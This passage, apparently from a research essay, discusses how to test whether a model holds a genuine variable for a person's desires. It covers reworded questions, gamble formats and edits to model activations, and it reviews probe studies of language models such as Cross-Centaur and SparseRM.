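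Turning the scale upside down tests whether the variable stays fixed when only the form of the question changes. Developers could also reword the question or present D alongside better and worse outcomes. These changes must preserve the question's meaning, which swapping "should" for "might" can alter. If the variable changes, the model may be wrong, or the woman may have no settled view of D. Developers could help distinguish these explanations by making the same changes to a question on which she clearly has a view, such as whether a program should run. This check is not enough by itself, because a variable that stayed at zero for every outcome would also pass.

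The gamble tests whether the variable predicts behaviour in a format the developer did not use to find it. The developer should choose the variable first and allow only a few adjustable numbers for the new format. Otherwise a flexible enough formula could convert her ratings into the right gambles, and almost any variable that kept outcomes in order would pass. If a simple formula does convert the ratings, that is only a small problem, because the developer can use the formula to recover the values.

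Changing the variable inside the model is the most demanding check, because it shows whether the model uses the variable or merely contains information that correlates with it. When the developer raises the variable for how much a person wants D, the predictions for her ratings, gambles and payments should all change to match. Her predicted rating of an unrelated outcome and her beliefs about the odds should stay about the same. To separate her desire from her click on a like button, the developer can also change only her beliefs in the model. If the model now represents her as wrongly thinking that she has received D, it should predict a satisfied answer, but the variable for how much she wants D should not change.

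"To match" relies on the normative assumption that people mostly pursue what they want. Without it, a reversed desire could pass every check.

### Evidence from inside language models

Recent studies have looked for something like a desire variable, with mixed results. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected the kind of data that Psych-101 lacks. Each of the 601 participants did tasks from two of four categories, one of which involved trade-offs between reward and risk or delay. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another.

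The model did use information about the individual. On the trade-off tasks, its error was 0.790 with the person's own earlier choices as input, 0.858 with somebody else's and 0.889 with none. The differences were smaller for the other categories.

Asano and colleagues then trained *probes*, small networks that predict a fact from a model's internal activations, to identify tendencies such as willingness to take risks. When the model had seen a person's choices in one trade-off task and the probe had to identify their tendency in another, accuracy was 0.749, compared with 0.531 for the same language model without the extra training. When the earlier choices came from a different category of task, accuracy was 0.477, compared with 0.438. This is some evidence that tendencies carry over to a new format, but mainly between similar tasks.

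After the model had processed people's choices in a slot-machine game, its activations did not clearly reveal how much risk the same people took in a card game. The pattern became clearer when the researchers added a description of the card game, although the model had seen none of those people's card choices. The model may have already represented each person's taste for risk and applied it to the new game. Or it may have started predicting card choices once the description identified the next game. The probe's target was a summary of those choices, so it would have succeeded in either case, and its success doesn't tell us which explanation is right.

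*SparseRM* (2025) offers weaker evidence. Its reward model uses features that sparse autoencoders found in Google's language model Gemma-2-9b-it. For a dataset about truthful answers, four of the ten most prominent features concerned whether a statement was correct, including one for untrue remarks. These are properties of the text, so a reward model could use them to predict approval without representing how much anyone wants the truth.

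Asano and colleagues read the model's activations but did not run the most demanding check, which is to change them. Researchers could find the direction in the same model's activations that tracks risk-taking in the card game, then shift one participant's activations along it toward more risk-taking. If the direction represents a taste for risk, the model should also predict riskier choices in a separate gambling task, while its predictions about waiting for a delayed reward should hardly change. If only the predicted card choices changed, the direction would represent a forecast of one kind of behaviour.
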